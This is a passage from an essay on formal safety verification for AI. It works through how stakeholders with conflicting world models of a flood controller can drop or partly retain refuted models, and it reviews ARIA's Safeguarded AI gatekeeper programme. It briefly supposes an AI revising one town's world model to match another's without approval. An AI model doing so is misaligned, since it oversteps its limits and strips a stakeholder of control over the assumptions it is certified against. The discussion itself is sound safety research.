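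Chatterjee and colleagues use a card game to show that evidence can refute a model either immediately or gradually. In one version, somebody has removed a card from a deck, and a player repeatedly draws a card and shuffles it back in. When she sees the seven of clubs, she knows it isn't the missing card. In the other version, somebody has added a duplicate card. She can guess that it's the card she draws most often, but she can never be certain, however long she plays. Similarly, a single jam refutes a model in which a gate can't jam, while a model that only gives the wrong odds for rising water becomes steadily less plausible.

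In the second situation the parties need to decide when to drop a model. Suppose they agree to drop M2 once the observations favour M1 by 1,000 to 1. If M2 is true, the chance of ever dropping it is at most one in 1,000, however long the AI runs. With the hourly readings used earlier, where one model puts the probability of a rise at 0.6 and the other at 0.4, it would typically take about 85 readings to reject the false model. Once M2 was dropped, the AI could switch from policy C to policy A, which fails a quarter as often under M1. Policy A would fail about 4% of the time if M2 were true, so the rule adds only about 0.004 percentage points to the risk in that case.

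That calculation assumes that M2 is either entirely right or entirely wrong. But a model can predict hourly readings poorly and still be the only one with the right figure for the dam, so dropping all of M2 would repeat a fault of the policy that shifts weights. Dalrymple and colleagues describe building world models out of modules, and the parties could use this approach to drop M2's account of the hourly readings and keep its account of the dam.

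Dropping a model otherwise affects a party much less than shifting weights does. East may lose its model, but it keeps its 25% limit, and the AI has to meet that limit in every remaining model. This approach also handles the flood gates, provided the evidence arrives before the high water. If enough gauge readings show that the river is in X, both towns' models will give a probability of nearly 1 that releasing the water floods the east bank. The controller then fails East's limit in East's own model, so a system that has to renew its certificate before opening the gates would not open them.

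In a mixture, a model's weight falls automatically as evidence counts against it. Bordais and Raskin show that dropping a model with a small weight changes the best achievable average by at most that weight, and their algorithm uses this to reduce computation. But if the permitted risk is 1%, a model with a weight of 0.5% could still account for half of it.

More ambitiously, the AI could repair the models itself. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should refine their world models as they act and be able to detect and correct departures from their specifications. This is attractive for a single owner, but if the AI revised East's model to match West's, East would no longer have its own model on the list. The parties would at least need to agree beforehand that each must approve changes to its own model.

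### What ARIA asked for

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder where Dalrymple was working when the framework paper appeared, has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI. The original plan was to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that use formal world models and safety specifications to check the behaviour of other AI systems. In October 2024, ARIA's call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (2024) offered £3.4 million for research on the social side of this work.

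The call sought bargaining methods for irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' "goals, risk tolerances, and preferences", but did not list differences in belief. It also asked how to find out a society's *risk curve*, which shows how often it will tolerate accidents that kill a given number of people. Comparing an AI's risk with that curve requires a world model to estimate how often such accidents would happen, and the call did not ask whose model to use.

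ARIA probably didn't exclude this deliberately. It said it was open to other lines of work, and for a broader discussion it referred applicants to ARCHES, which says that a system serving several stakeholders might need to model the differences in their beliefs explicitly. The programme also targeted fields such as energy and telecommunications, where engineers often share a model of how the equipment behaves. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the six teams it funded. One, led by Markus Brill at the University of Warwick, is using social choice theory to aggregate safety preferences. Another is working on ways to verify AI safety while preserving privacy, which might help parties who want to keep their models secret.

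ARIA has since moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. According to Ammann, who now directs the programme, AI has advanced faster than ARIA expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The thesis keeps the work on aggregating preferences and attitudes to risk, and extends it to cases where information about them is incomplete, but still doesn't mention conflicting beliefs under that heading.

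Other parts of the thesis come closer. Ammann wants tools that help stakeholders state their assumptions, including when knowledge is "held across multiple parties", and monitors that compare observations with the model while a system runs. She also points out that a proof is little use unless people are willing to rely on it, and West has no reason to rely on a proof based on East's model.

If AI makes proofs easy to produce, a growing share of mistakes will come from the specifications and assumptions, as noted in the thesis. Two towns could use the planned tools to negotiate a 25% limit, state their assumptions clearly, and each obtain a valid proof that the flood controller meets it. Since ARIA intends to store certificates alongside the world models they certify, checking every party's limit against every stored model and showing all the parties the results would be a modest addition.
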